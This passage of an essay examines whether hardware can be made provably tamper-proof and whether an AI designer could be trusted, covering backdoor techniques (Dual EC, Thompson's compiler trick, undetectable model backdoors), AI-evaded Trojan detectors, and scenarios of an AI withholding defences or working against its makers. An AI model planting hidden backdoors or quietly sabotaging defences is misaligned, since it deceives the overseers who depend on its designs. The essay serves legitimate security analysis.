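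Davidad argues that a complete description may be possible because whatever enters or leaves a volume has to cross its surface. He suggests listing every way that heat, force, sound or electromagnetic signals could cross the surface, putting sensors on it to detect intrusion, and generating noise to mask leaks. He says this "seems like it should be physically possible", though he considers physical security less certain than software security. The list would have to be complete, because the proof would not cover anything the designer left out.

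### Between the proof and the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used program-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and describes a substantial difficulty in getting from each to the next. A proof usually shows that the implementation meets the specification. Someone still has to establish that the specification captures what people want and that the physical device behaves like the implementation.

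The bank card shows how a program differs from the device that runs it. On a real chip, comparing the PIN and subtracting 1 from *n* happen at different moments. A thief can watch the card's power draw, which changes when the chip starts to save the new value of *n*, and cut the power before the save finishes. The card has then checked a wrong PIN without using up a try, so *w* + *n* is now 4. The thief can repeat this for all 10,000 PINs.

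Some early smartcards had this weakness. The proof is valid, but it assumes that nobody can interrupt an entry partway through. The fix is to subtract 1 from *n* before checking the PIN, and restore *n* only if the PIN is right. Cutting the power can then only lose the thief a try, so *w* + *n* never rises above 3. The designer can prove this version correct too, but only after somebody has thought of cutting the power.

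Advocates of provable safety want to close the gap with a "world model", a mathematical description of the device's surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. For example, he thinks the proposal that DNA synthesisers should prove each sequence harmless to humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A proof for a monitoring device would be less ambitious, since its designer needs to model metal, silicon and radiation but not the human body.

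Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* discusses the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in it, but they did not prove that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Tamper protection must also withstand attackers, who will deliberately look for whatever the proof omits.

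Dickson also asks how a user could know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. The real circuit might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret change, and checking every wire could mean taking the machine apart. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive and continuous inspection. A proof therefore cannot replace inspectors in arms control, though this is a smaller problem if they would be visiting anyway.

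Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has worked on cryptography, doubts that designers can even state the right theorem. In the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, he pointed out that cryptographers took decades to define ideas much simpler than the safety of an AI-run society. He had long feared that someone would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of safety, as he had often seen happen in cryptography. People could easily make the second mistake with Shannon's theorem about the one-time pad, because anyone who reads "perfect secrecy" as "perfect security" will not expect an enemy to be able to change WAIT to MOVE in an encrypted message.

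Wi-Fi is a more recent example. Researchers had proved that when a laptop and a router agree on a key under the WPA2 standard, the key stays secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key a second time. This reset a counter, so the device encrypted new messages with random-looking digits it had already used, the same error as using a one-time pad twice. The key stayed secret, as the proof guaranteed, but the earlier researchers had not modeled how a device installs the key.

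Omohundro responds to such objections that every formal security claim holds only against a stated class of attackers. Critics can then challenge the designer's specific assumptions about which actions an attacker can take. For the most important systems, he would choose the widest class, any agent that obeys the laws of physics. He also told Dickson that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions, and that designers can choose systems that are easy to verify instead of trying to verify whatever systems already exist.

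Even when the laws of physics are known, nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole chip atom by atom, so engineers use approximations. Omohundro acknowledges that an opponent may be able to act on a deeper level of physics where the approximation fails. In one of his examples, an engineer's calculation of a steel beam's strength is worthless if someone has altered the steel during manufacture. Another is the Rowhammer attack on memory chips, in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows beside them. A proof about the chip's logic would not cover this attack because, in the logic, neighbouring rows do not affect each other. Omohundro thinks a full solution would need a model of the chip's materials and electromagnetic fields.

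Such a model would have to include its own margin of error. Omohundro suggests calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the true value, and proving that no range includes a dangerous value. But simple methods produce ranges that are far too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of *x* − *x* separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods track how quantities depend on each other, but they take more computation, and in a complicated system the ranges can still become too wide for the proof.

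Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding these errors among the challenges they want other researchers to solve, so justifying tamper protection from physics is still a research programme. Omohundro's answer only partly meets Wei Dai's objection, because specifying the attacker does not ensure that the list of possible actions is complete. If the class of attackers is "anyone who obeys the laws of physics", the list is complete by definition, but the designer then has to derive everything from physics, and nobody knows how to do that for a whole device.

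### The unpickable lock

In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested testing the approach on a smaller problem, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber took the bet.

Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Leaving aside a draw, this is a good bet for Goldhaber only if he has more than a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. The terms work in two stages:

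| Date | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | No formally verified lock design exists, or the proof does not cover mechanical picking, or nobody has made at least three matching locks | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | An expert has picked such a lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts, for example at the hacker conference Defcon, and all have failed | Goldhaber wins |
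| Either date | It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody credible tried to pick one | Each gives half his stake to charity |

The lock's design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick it must be able to study the design beforehand. The second condition applies Kerckhoffs's principle to a physical lock. The two men also agreed on an arbiter from LessWrong, the website where they made the bet.

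Lock picking illustrates what the designer would have to prove. An ordinary lock contains a row of spring-loaded pins, and the right key lifts each pin to the right height so that the cylinder can turn. Five pins with ten possible heights each allow 100,000 different keys. But no manufacturer can align the parts perfectly, so when a picker gently turns the cylinder, one pin jams before the others. The picker raises that pin until it gives slightly, then moves on to the next one that jams. This takes at most 50 trials instead of 100,000, because the lock leaks information about each part of the key separately, much as the Dallas chip let Kuhn work on one byte at a time.

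Omohundro would separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. Someone at the keyhole could then learn only whether a complete key was right. The designer would have to describe every part of the mechanism, including how far manufactured parts may differ from the drawing, and specify the picker's tools, forces and time. The designer would then have to prove that, for every lock within those tolerances and every sequence of permitted actions, the picker can do no better than try whole keys.

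No proof can rule out trying whole keys, because the lock has to open for the right one. Trying a thousand keys at ten seconds each would take under three hours, so a lock that met only the minimum in the bet would be easy to open this way. Trying a million would take up to 116 days. The designer could also add a mechanism that forces a delay after each wrong key, but the proof would then have to cover that mechanism.

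The terms do not specify whether trying every key counts as picking. A commenter asked about an electronic device shaped like a key, with cuts of adjustable depth and pressure sensors to measure the lock's response. Another thought that a custom-built machine should count if it leaves the lock undamaged, even if it works in a way no locksmith would expect, but that a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket should not. The terms also do not specify whether a picker may listen to the mechanism through a microphone or shake the whole door. One participant argued that defining "picking" was a large part of verifying the lock, so the bettors should let the arbiter judge whatever definition the designer used.

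Goldhaber later put his chances of winning below 10%, which is about his break-even point. He had expected at least one relevant project to begin within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might achieve in the time left. The discussion of the bet records no qualifying lock. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless a verified design and three matching locks exist by 31 December 2026.

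If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, that would support his forecast, which allowed for nobody trying, and his doubts about how quickly such projects can move. It would be weak evidence about whether a proof can cover a physical object. Investigators would learn much more if an expert picked a finished lock, because they could find out whether the parts didn't match the design, the definition of picking was too narrow, or the model left out something about the metal.

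## What changes if the designer is more capable than the attackers?

A proof protects a device only against attacks that the designer's description covers. Human designers have repeatedly left something out, and a more capable designer might leave out less. The case for AI-designed protection rests on four premises:

1. The AI can search through more attacks than people can.
2. It can keep changing the design until none of those attacks works.
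3. People cannot find the attacks that the AI missed.
4. The factory builds the device as the AI designed it.

If premises 2, 3 and 4 are true, people cannot break the device, even if it has flaws. Premise 1 supports premise 3 but does not prove it, because an AI that tries a million attacks for every one that people try could still miss the one that works.

### Searching for attacks

AI already does much of the routine work of checking a chip's design before manufacture. The April survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools that list what a chip must protect, work out how someone might attack it, plan and write tests, draft the properties a formal proof should establish, and suggest repairs.

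They also ran an automated AI workflow on one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module passes configuration requests to the accelerator's other parts. The AI found that the module never checks whether the sender has permission, and wrote test requests to demonstrate this. In simulation, 30 of the 31 requests reached working parts of the accelerator, and the workflow flagged all 30 as violations. The remaining request went to an address that no part uses.

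The 30 violations all come from a single missing check, which may be harmless because the chip around the module could block unauthorised requests before they arrive. Hasan and colleagues therefore limited their conclusion to the module, and they insist that engineers back up AI output with simulation and formal proof. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, followed the same rule in three contests to find flaws that the organisers had planted in a chip design. They treated a language model's findings as candidates until a conventional simulation or formal check confirmed them.

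The strongest recent results concern roots of trust, the small chips or parts of chips that check a machine's software when it starts and sign its attestations. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) describe a system in *Mjolnir* in which one AI agent inspects each source file for security flaws, another tries to refute its findings, and a third writes a test that triggers the flaw. They ran it on six parts of three open-source projects, about 72,000 lines of code. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security flaws, although some may be duplicates from different runs.

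To measure what the system misses, the team also ran it on an older version of one project's code, in which maintainers had since fixed 34 flaws:

| Type of flaw | Known flaws | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published with a security advisory | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed without an advisory | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Missing extra hardening | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 17 |

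The hardening flaws, which include side channels and secrets left in memory, are especially relevant to tamper protection. The searching agents found a few of them, but the reviewing agent dismissed them all. With the stronger model, Argon, it dismissed two cases of leftover data because the software offered no way to read that data, but an attacker who can open the chip may be able to read it without the software.

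The system also never attacks a physical chip, so it can report that a design lacks a required defence against voltage glitches, but not whether an existing defence works. AI tools also handle some kinds of design less well than others. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (August 2026), a survey, found that they did not account for which parts should trust each other in packages that combine chips from several makers. Premise 1 is therefore already plausible for code and circuit logic, but it has much less support for attacks with needles, lasers and acid.

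Human experts still had to judge the findings, and they often disagreed. At least two maintainers judged each of 56 findings from MacDonald and colleagues' system and simpler AI set-ups, and pairs of reviewers agreed 51% of the time, about as often as chance would produce. One reviewer counted missing safeguards as flaws, while another gave more weight to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself. A better AI model would not resolve this, because the reviewers were in effect using different threat models.

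### Redesigning until nothing works

Finding flaws only helps a designer who can fix them. In *HardSecBench* (2026), a test with 924 hardware and firmware tasks, many models wrote designs that worked but lacked critical protections, though explicit security instructions helped. In *SecRTL-Bench* (2026), which contains 413 flaws planted in real chip designs, models' repairs passed functional tests more often than security tests.

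In *Can Agents Secure Hardware?*, Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues (2026) automated the whole cycle of designing, attacking and redesigning a logic lock. Logic locking adds gates to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with the right key. It is meant to stop a factory or a thief from copying the chip. One AI agent planned where to put the extra gates and another specified the lock. Ordinary software then built the circuit, tested it and attacked it. If the attack recovered the key easily, a third agent revised the lock.

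The attacker has the locked design and a working chip to question. The attack goes as follows:

1. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs.
2. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip and notes the correct output.
3. The solver discards every key that would have given a different output.
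4. It repeats these steps until all the remaining keys behave identically.

The solver recovered the right key in all cases, but longer keys made the attack harder. It needed an average of eight to ten questions, depending on which model had designed the lock, even though the longest keys had 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values.

This is weak evidence about what AI could eventually do. The best of the three models was GPT-5, which is now old, and the agents had to choose from a few established styles of lock. A stronger model that could invent its own type of lock might do better. But the experiment shows that repeated attack and redesign may not produce a design that survives, since every design the designer can produce may be weak.

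Even when the cycle does end, the design has survived only the attacks in the test. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes a system called TrojanGYM, in which an AI hides a malicious circuit in a chip design and rearranges it until an automated detector no longer detects it. The circuits evaded detection in 83% of cases while remaining malicious. A well-meaning designer who revises a device until its tests find nothing can accidentally do the same, leaving only the flaws that those tests cannot detect.

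### Finding what the AI missed

AI can now design whole chips. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in March, in *Design Conductor*, that their AI agent took 12 hours to turn a 219-word description into a processor layout ready for manufacture. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that produced such a layout from a description of a small system with 224,181 logic cells. Both designs were ordinary processors, not protective devices. When *Design Conductor* appeared, the technology journalist James noted that no AI-designed chip had yet been physically made.

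No one appears to have published a test in which people try to break a protection designed by an AI. The attacker in Ghimire and colleagues' experiment was a program, and SETH Lab's July 2026 *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* invited AI agents to attack chip designs. So there is no direct evidence for or against premise 3, that people cannot find what the AI missed.

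For current systems, the indirect evidence counts against premise 3, which requires that people find no flaws that the AI misses. In MacDonald and colleagues' test, the stronger model missed 17 flaws that maintainers had fixed, so somebody, perhaps with other tools, had found them. Mozilla's observation that its AI had found nothing beyond the ability of an elite human researcher does not support the premise, because it does not show that the AI can find everything people can.

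A single search also misses much of what the same AI could find. In five runs on the same code with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and five in exactly two. Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and their standard formula gives 4/5 × 16² / (2 × 5), or about 20 more issues that further runs would probably find. The estimate is rough because the team matched issues by their position in the code. Changing the model also reveals more issues. Three models left 44 distinct issues open between them, and 36 of these came from only one model.

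A much more capable AI might close these gaps, at least for a small program that it can search many times. Physical attacks are harder to defend against, because states keep their methods secret. The draft SL5 standard assumes that a state's knowledge may be years ahead of anything public. An AI that learned about chips from published work would have to rediscover the secret methods, and might need a laboratory to do so.

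### Ten thousand switches

Human designers have proposed a protection that does not depend on finding every attack. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into an AI chip so that it stops working unless a regulator or a group of states keeps authorising its use. Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers up, the block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out of the chip.
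2. The authorising body signs that number and returns the signature as a licence.
3. The block checks the licence against a public key wired into its circuit and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

An old licence will not work because the block will have generated a new number. Attackers cannot steal a secret from the block because it does not hold one. Cutting the block out would not help the owner either, because the chip needs the work the block does. Attackers usually need only one flaw, but here they have to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the chip.

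The blocks take up little space. Each needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion.

Suppose an attacker can bypass a block by editing its circuit, and each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact. If the edits succeed or fail independently and the attacker has to bypass all *n* blocks, the chance of success is 0.999ⁿ. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the blocks share a flaw that lets the attacker open them together. The chance of success becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.999ⁿ:

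| Number of blocks | Attacker succeeds if there is no shared flaw | Attacker succeeds with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 39.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5.0% |

Adding blocks beyond a few thousand hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. The attacker's effort also depends on whether there is a shared flaw. At one hour per edit, a machine would need more than a year to bypass 10,000 blocks on a single chip, and Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. But an attacker only has to find a shared flaw once.

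Such a flaw is a realistic possibility. Petrie's main design relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and some outsiders suspect that the undisclosed discoveries of 2026 affect elliptic curves. If they are right, a mathematical result could let an attacker forge licences for every block on every chip.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use other signature schemes, including ones meant to resist quantum computers. Some would share a secret key with the authorising body. Others would store 10,000 secret bits and require each licence to quote 50 of them, which needs no cryptography. He estimates that after five years of monthly licences, an attacker would still need about a year to guess a valid one. If the chip needs every kind of block in order to run, and each of three kinds has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³,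 or about 0.01%.

Adding more blocks takes space on the chip but little skill. A better designer would help mainly with shared flaws, by finding them and by producing many different kinds of block, which might take human teams years. But different designs from one designer may share a mistaken assumption. Using separate designers doesn't guarantee independent flaws either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students separately wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

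Adding redundancy can even weaken protection. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) tested a chip that splits its secrets into random shares, which in theory becomes safer with more shares. The researchers used the chip's power consumption to tell whether decryption had succeeded, and they were right 97.9% of the time with four shares and 98.5% with six. The chip processed the shares in parallel, which strengthened the leak. A designer who relied on the theory alone would have made the chip slightly less secure by adding shares.

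### Four kinds of attacker

All four premises could be true if the attackers work without AI. A capable designer could search the software for flaws far more thoroughly than those attackers could, and make physical attacks slow and expensive. But few serious attackers will work without AI for long. Knechtel and colleagues describe a contest in which people with minimal hardware expertise used AI to find weaknesses in chip designs and insert malicious circuits.

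If the attackers have an equally capable AI, premise 3 fails, because they can find what the designer's AI missed. In MacDonald and colleagues' five runs with one model, each run reported on average about three issues that none of the other four had. A designer who stopped after four runs and fixed every reported issue would have left about three for an attacker's first run to find. The designer can search longer, but a state could afford to do the same, since a thousand runs at about $180 each would cost about $180,000. The outcome depends on who searches more and on how simple the design is.

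An AI as capable as the designer helps attackers less with physical work. An attacker who knows how to bypass one of Petrie's blocks still has to make thousands of precise edits on every chip, unless the AI finds a shared flaw.

Attackers with a later, better AI also undermine premise 1, because the designer's search for flaws ended when the device was delivered. In the test on 34 known flaws, Gemini 4 Argon found all ten that Gemini 3.8 Flash had found, plus seven more. A maker who had relied on Flash would have left those seven for an attacker with Argon. Updates can repair some software, but flaws in the circuits or in a chip's permanent start-up code remain for as long as the chip is in use. A valid proof stays valid when a better AI arrives, and a physical obstacle stays effective unless that AI also provides better tools or a way round it.

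People who control the factory can make premise 4 false without outthinking the designer. They can leave out a sensor or change a few wires so that the finished chip no longer matches the design. Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing images of their circuits with the design. If the factory has altered 100 chips out of 10,000, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it has altered only ten, the chance is about 26%.

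Sampling therefore suits Petrie's purpose, since an attacker who wants thousands of usable chips has to alter thousands. It gives less assurance about a monitoring device if a few altered copies could hide a secret project. Inspectors also destroy the chips they examine, so they never examine the ones that go into use. A more capable designer could make chips easier to inspect, but somebody would still have to inspect them.

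### Is a superior designer necessary?

Some people who reject the maxim think that human engineers can already make an unhackable device, provided it is simple. The device would run only a program fixed in permanent memory and accept only short, authenticated messages in a set format. Three separate computers could vote on each result, so that disturbing one would not change the outcome. Many well-known attacks, including most versions of Rowhammer, need the target to run the attacker's code, which this device would never do.

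This is a good argument about attackers who can only send messages. But people who make it usually assume that guards keep attackers away from the machine, and they tend to treat a computer in an attacker's hands as lost. Keeping the code small doesn't guarantee security either. MacDonald and colleagues found three previously unknown flaws in only 1,300 lines of start-up code for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. In another component with 14,300 lines, none of the flaws their system reported passed its own review.

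The task also limits how simple a device can be. Recognising a forbidden AI training run may require complicated software and frequent updates. A device that only counts operations and signs the total could be far simpler, because inspectors would interpret the figures elsewhere.

Another dispute, about who would own the more capable designer, arose over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI that its makers wrongly trust kills almost everyone in 2030. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains enormous new powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve.

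Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders in the end, because if superintelligent bug-finders were widely available, developers would use them to find flaws before releasing their software. He concedes that an attacker who alone had such a tool would find many flaws. He expects some flaws to survive where human intentions are hard to specify, or where nobody needs high security, but not in a system that keeps people alive. He wants similar progress in hardware, with factories that make critical parts in a way that others can verify. He accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead.

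Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks that is likely. In his scenario, the leading AI companies absorb or crush their rivals, and nobody else can build the defensive tools in time. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that AI would build these tools. If the best AIs were allied against people, they could fail to produce the crucial defences, or produce poor ones.

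Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that a company's staff could ask their AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence, and separately ask human experts for theirs. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that the staff could not distinguish an AI that was acting reasonably, if not quite as they would like, from one working against them. He thought some would become suspicious but would not be able to persuade enough of the others. Kokotajlo also feared that a six-month lead would be decisive, whereas Davidson thought it might not be, because building physical infrastructure takes years.

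Davidson's check would work best where people can recognise a good defence even if they could not have invented it. For a chip, they might notice that the AI had left out a useful sensor, but they could not notice that it lacked a defence against an attack nobody had thought of.

Buterin's remedy of spreading the best tools widely would help anyone whose software can receive updates. It would help less with a sealed device held by a rival, because the rival would get the new tools too.

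## Could the designer leave a hidden way in?

An AI that withheld a good defence would leave a gap for any attacker to find. It could also build in a backdoor, a hidden way into the system that only it knew about. Backdoors make it partly true that designers can always break their own designs. The designer of a sound system has no advantage over anyone else who has read the design, but a designer can also build an unsound system that looks sound, and people sold such systems to customers for decades.

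### The cipher company that the CIA owned

From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, draws on internal histories from both intelligence services, which present the operation as a triumph.

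The arrangement began at a 1951 dinner in Washington between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and William Friedman, the cryptologist who had reviewed Poe's record fifteen years earlier. They reached a "gentlemen's understanding" (National Security Archive, 2020), and Hagelin began selling his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In the 1960s he needed help to move from gears to electronic circuits, and the NSA supplied designs. One of its analysts had realised that a circuit could seem to produce endless random characters while repeating itself often enough for the NSA to crack the pattern. A repeating key exposes messages in the same way as a one-time pad used twice.

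The company made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. Its owners wanted weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as mistakes if anyone found them.

The company's own engineers came closest to exposing the scheme. In 1977 the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. A year later the chief executive hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague became convinced they could crack one machine by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. The agencies then recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, to help devise weaknesses that were harder to detect. When Argentina grew suspicious during the Falklands War, Widman told its officials that their main machine was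 unbreakable, and they kept buying the company's machines.

The Soviet Union and China escaped because they suspected the company's ties to the West and never bought its machines. Buyers of an AI's design might be worse off than Argentina was, because there might be no engineer bright enough to notice a hidden way in.

### Constants that come with a key

Anyone who could find the flaws in Crypto AG's machines could use them. A more careful designer can make a backdoor that works only with a secret key. Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA provided and NIST standardised in 2006, allowed for such a backdoor. Programs use random numbers to make encryption keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can usually read the messages those keys protect.

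Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the backdoor works. The generator uses two public constants, P and Q. A toy version can use ordinary arithmetic, with P = 10 and Q = 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs 5ˢ, then replaces *s* with 10ˢ:

| Secret number *s* | Output (5ˢ) | Next secret number (10ˢ) |
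|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 13 |

Suppose the person who chose the constants picked a private number, *d* = 3, and set P to 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. If they see the output 17, they can calculate 17³ = 4,913, which leaves 14. That is the generator's next secret number, so they can predict every later output. This works because (5ˢ)³ equals (5³)ˢ, which leaves the same remainder as 10ˢ.

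With numbers this small, anyone can find *d* by trial. The real constants are points on an elliptic curve, and computing *d* from them would mean solving the problem whose difficulty keeps elliptic-curve cryptography secure. If AI has now broken elliptic curves, as some outsiders suspect, whoever has the method could compute *d* too. To test the danger, Bernstein and other researchers put their own constants, with a known *d*, into real encryption software. The attack took less than three seconds against one of the programs.

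Every pair of constants on such a curve has some *d*, so nobody can tell from the constants whether anyone knows it. An honest designer could have published the same pair and thrown *d* away, so the evidence against the NSA comes from its conduct. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. A colleague on the project replied that it was in essence a public key for some random private key. Q could have been generated in a way that made *d* much harder to know, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea". NIST later described how users could choose their own constants, but under its rules products that did so could not get FIPS 140 certification. Reuters reported that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. Two Microsoft researchers publicly explained the danger in 2007, but dozens of software libraries still offered Dual EC in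 2013. That year, press reports on classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the weakness was deliberate.

Someone else can also take over a backdoor. The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual EC with its own Q, and said that a second generator processed the output before it left the device. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that a programming error made the device skip the second generator. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code. An intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, and could decrypt customers' traffic if they knew the matching *d*.

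### A compiler that hides its own changes

A buyer might hope to find a backdoor by reading the program. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why this is not enough when the compiler may be corrupt. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a trick with three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it makes that program accept an extra password known to the attacker.
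2. Change the compiler again so that, whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile and install this compiler, then delete both changes from its source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every new compiler built with the old one inherits the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. Wheeler notes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (ACSAC 2005) that Karger and Schell had published the idea in 1974. Thompson also carried out the attack on another system, whose owners never noticed.

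A proof about source code has the same gap unless it also covers the compiler's output, which the original seL4 proof did not. Chip designers depend on similar software that turns their description of a circuit into a layout for the factory. Thompson warned that such tricks become harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-placed one in a processor's internal code would be almost impossible to find.

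### Models with a secret trigger

A monitoring device might use a trained model to judge whether a chip's activity looks like a forbidden training run. Nobody wrote the rules inside such a model line by line, so there is no source code to read.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company could hide a trigger in the model and then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits of the requested amount to change to guarantee approval. The bank's accuracy tests would miss the trigger because ordinary applications almost never contain it.

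One kind of backdoor can be added to any model. The company adds a check that treats some digits of the application as a digital signature on the rest, and approves the loan if the signature is valid. A tester who only submits applications would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor. A tester who looks inside the model may see the check, but still cannot produce an application that triggers it. This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which most cryptography also assumes.

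Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from testers who have every weight and all the training data. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and never change during training. The dishonest trainer draws those weights from a distribution that looks like an ordinary bell curve except along one secret direction, where they bunch into stripes. Anyone who knows the direction can flip the model's answer by slightly changing the input. An efficient (polynomial-time) test for the stripes would also solve lattice problems that experts believe to be hard. These problems involve arbitrary lattices, without the extra structure that Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits.

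*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key to this backdoor can efficiently find changes that work even better than the trainer's, so the key gives its owner no special power. The paper's own backdoor works for deep networks and gives the trainer an enormous advantage. The trainer knows a secret change that barely affects the model's output when added to any input, so the model treats two very different inputs as nearly the same. But the first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much.

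No test can reliably detect this backdoor, however much computing power it uses, because honest models of this type contain such changes too. Nobody can find these changes efficiently, but the dishonest trainer knows one in advance. Both here and in Dual EC, the backdoor consists of something the designer knows, so even a perfect inspection of the product could not reveal it.

It is less clear whether anyone can do this to the networks in everyday use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in standard image classifiers that worked more than 93% of the time on one common image dataset. They proved that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from the original model with random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such noisy weights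 do not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair test should accept any model that works properly, including a noisy one. But if buyers could recognise the noise, they could refuse all noisy models and lose little. Eggen and colleagues have their own method for modern networks but only conjecture that nobody can detect it.

An attacker who can tamper only with training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn a trigger rule just from the labels on its training examples, so can a defender. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used and can run the same training. The result does not cover attackers who set the weights or choose the random numbers, and an AI that designed and trained a model could do both.

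### Checking a design nobody could have made

People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for years finding the factors, but anyone can check them with a pencil in an hour. It is harder to check that a design has no backdoor, because the claim covers everything the design might do, and a reviewer who finds nothing may have missed something.

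A machine-checked proof that the design meets its specification can settle part of that claim, because no valid proof exists if a backdoor violates the specification, however clever the designer is. The designer can still put the backdoor in something the specification does not cover, for example by making a chip's power use reveal the key. A proof can also rest on a false assumption about people. Someone could prove that Dual EC's output is unpredictable to anyone who does not know *d*, but no proof about the generator can show that the NSA discarded *d*.

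Goldwasser and colleagues considered asking a model's trainer to prove that it had run an agreed training program on agreed data. Their hidden-stripe backdoor would survive this check because it needs only rigged random numbers, so the client would also have to control the source of those numbers. The researchers also point out that the check suits a client who is buying computing power. A client who is buying expertise has no agreed program to check against, and the same is true of people who hire an AI because it is the better designer.

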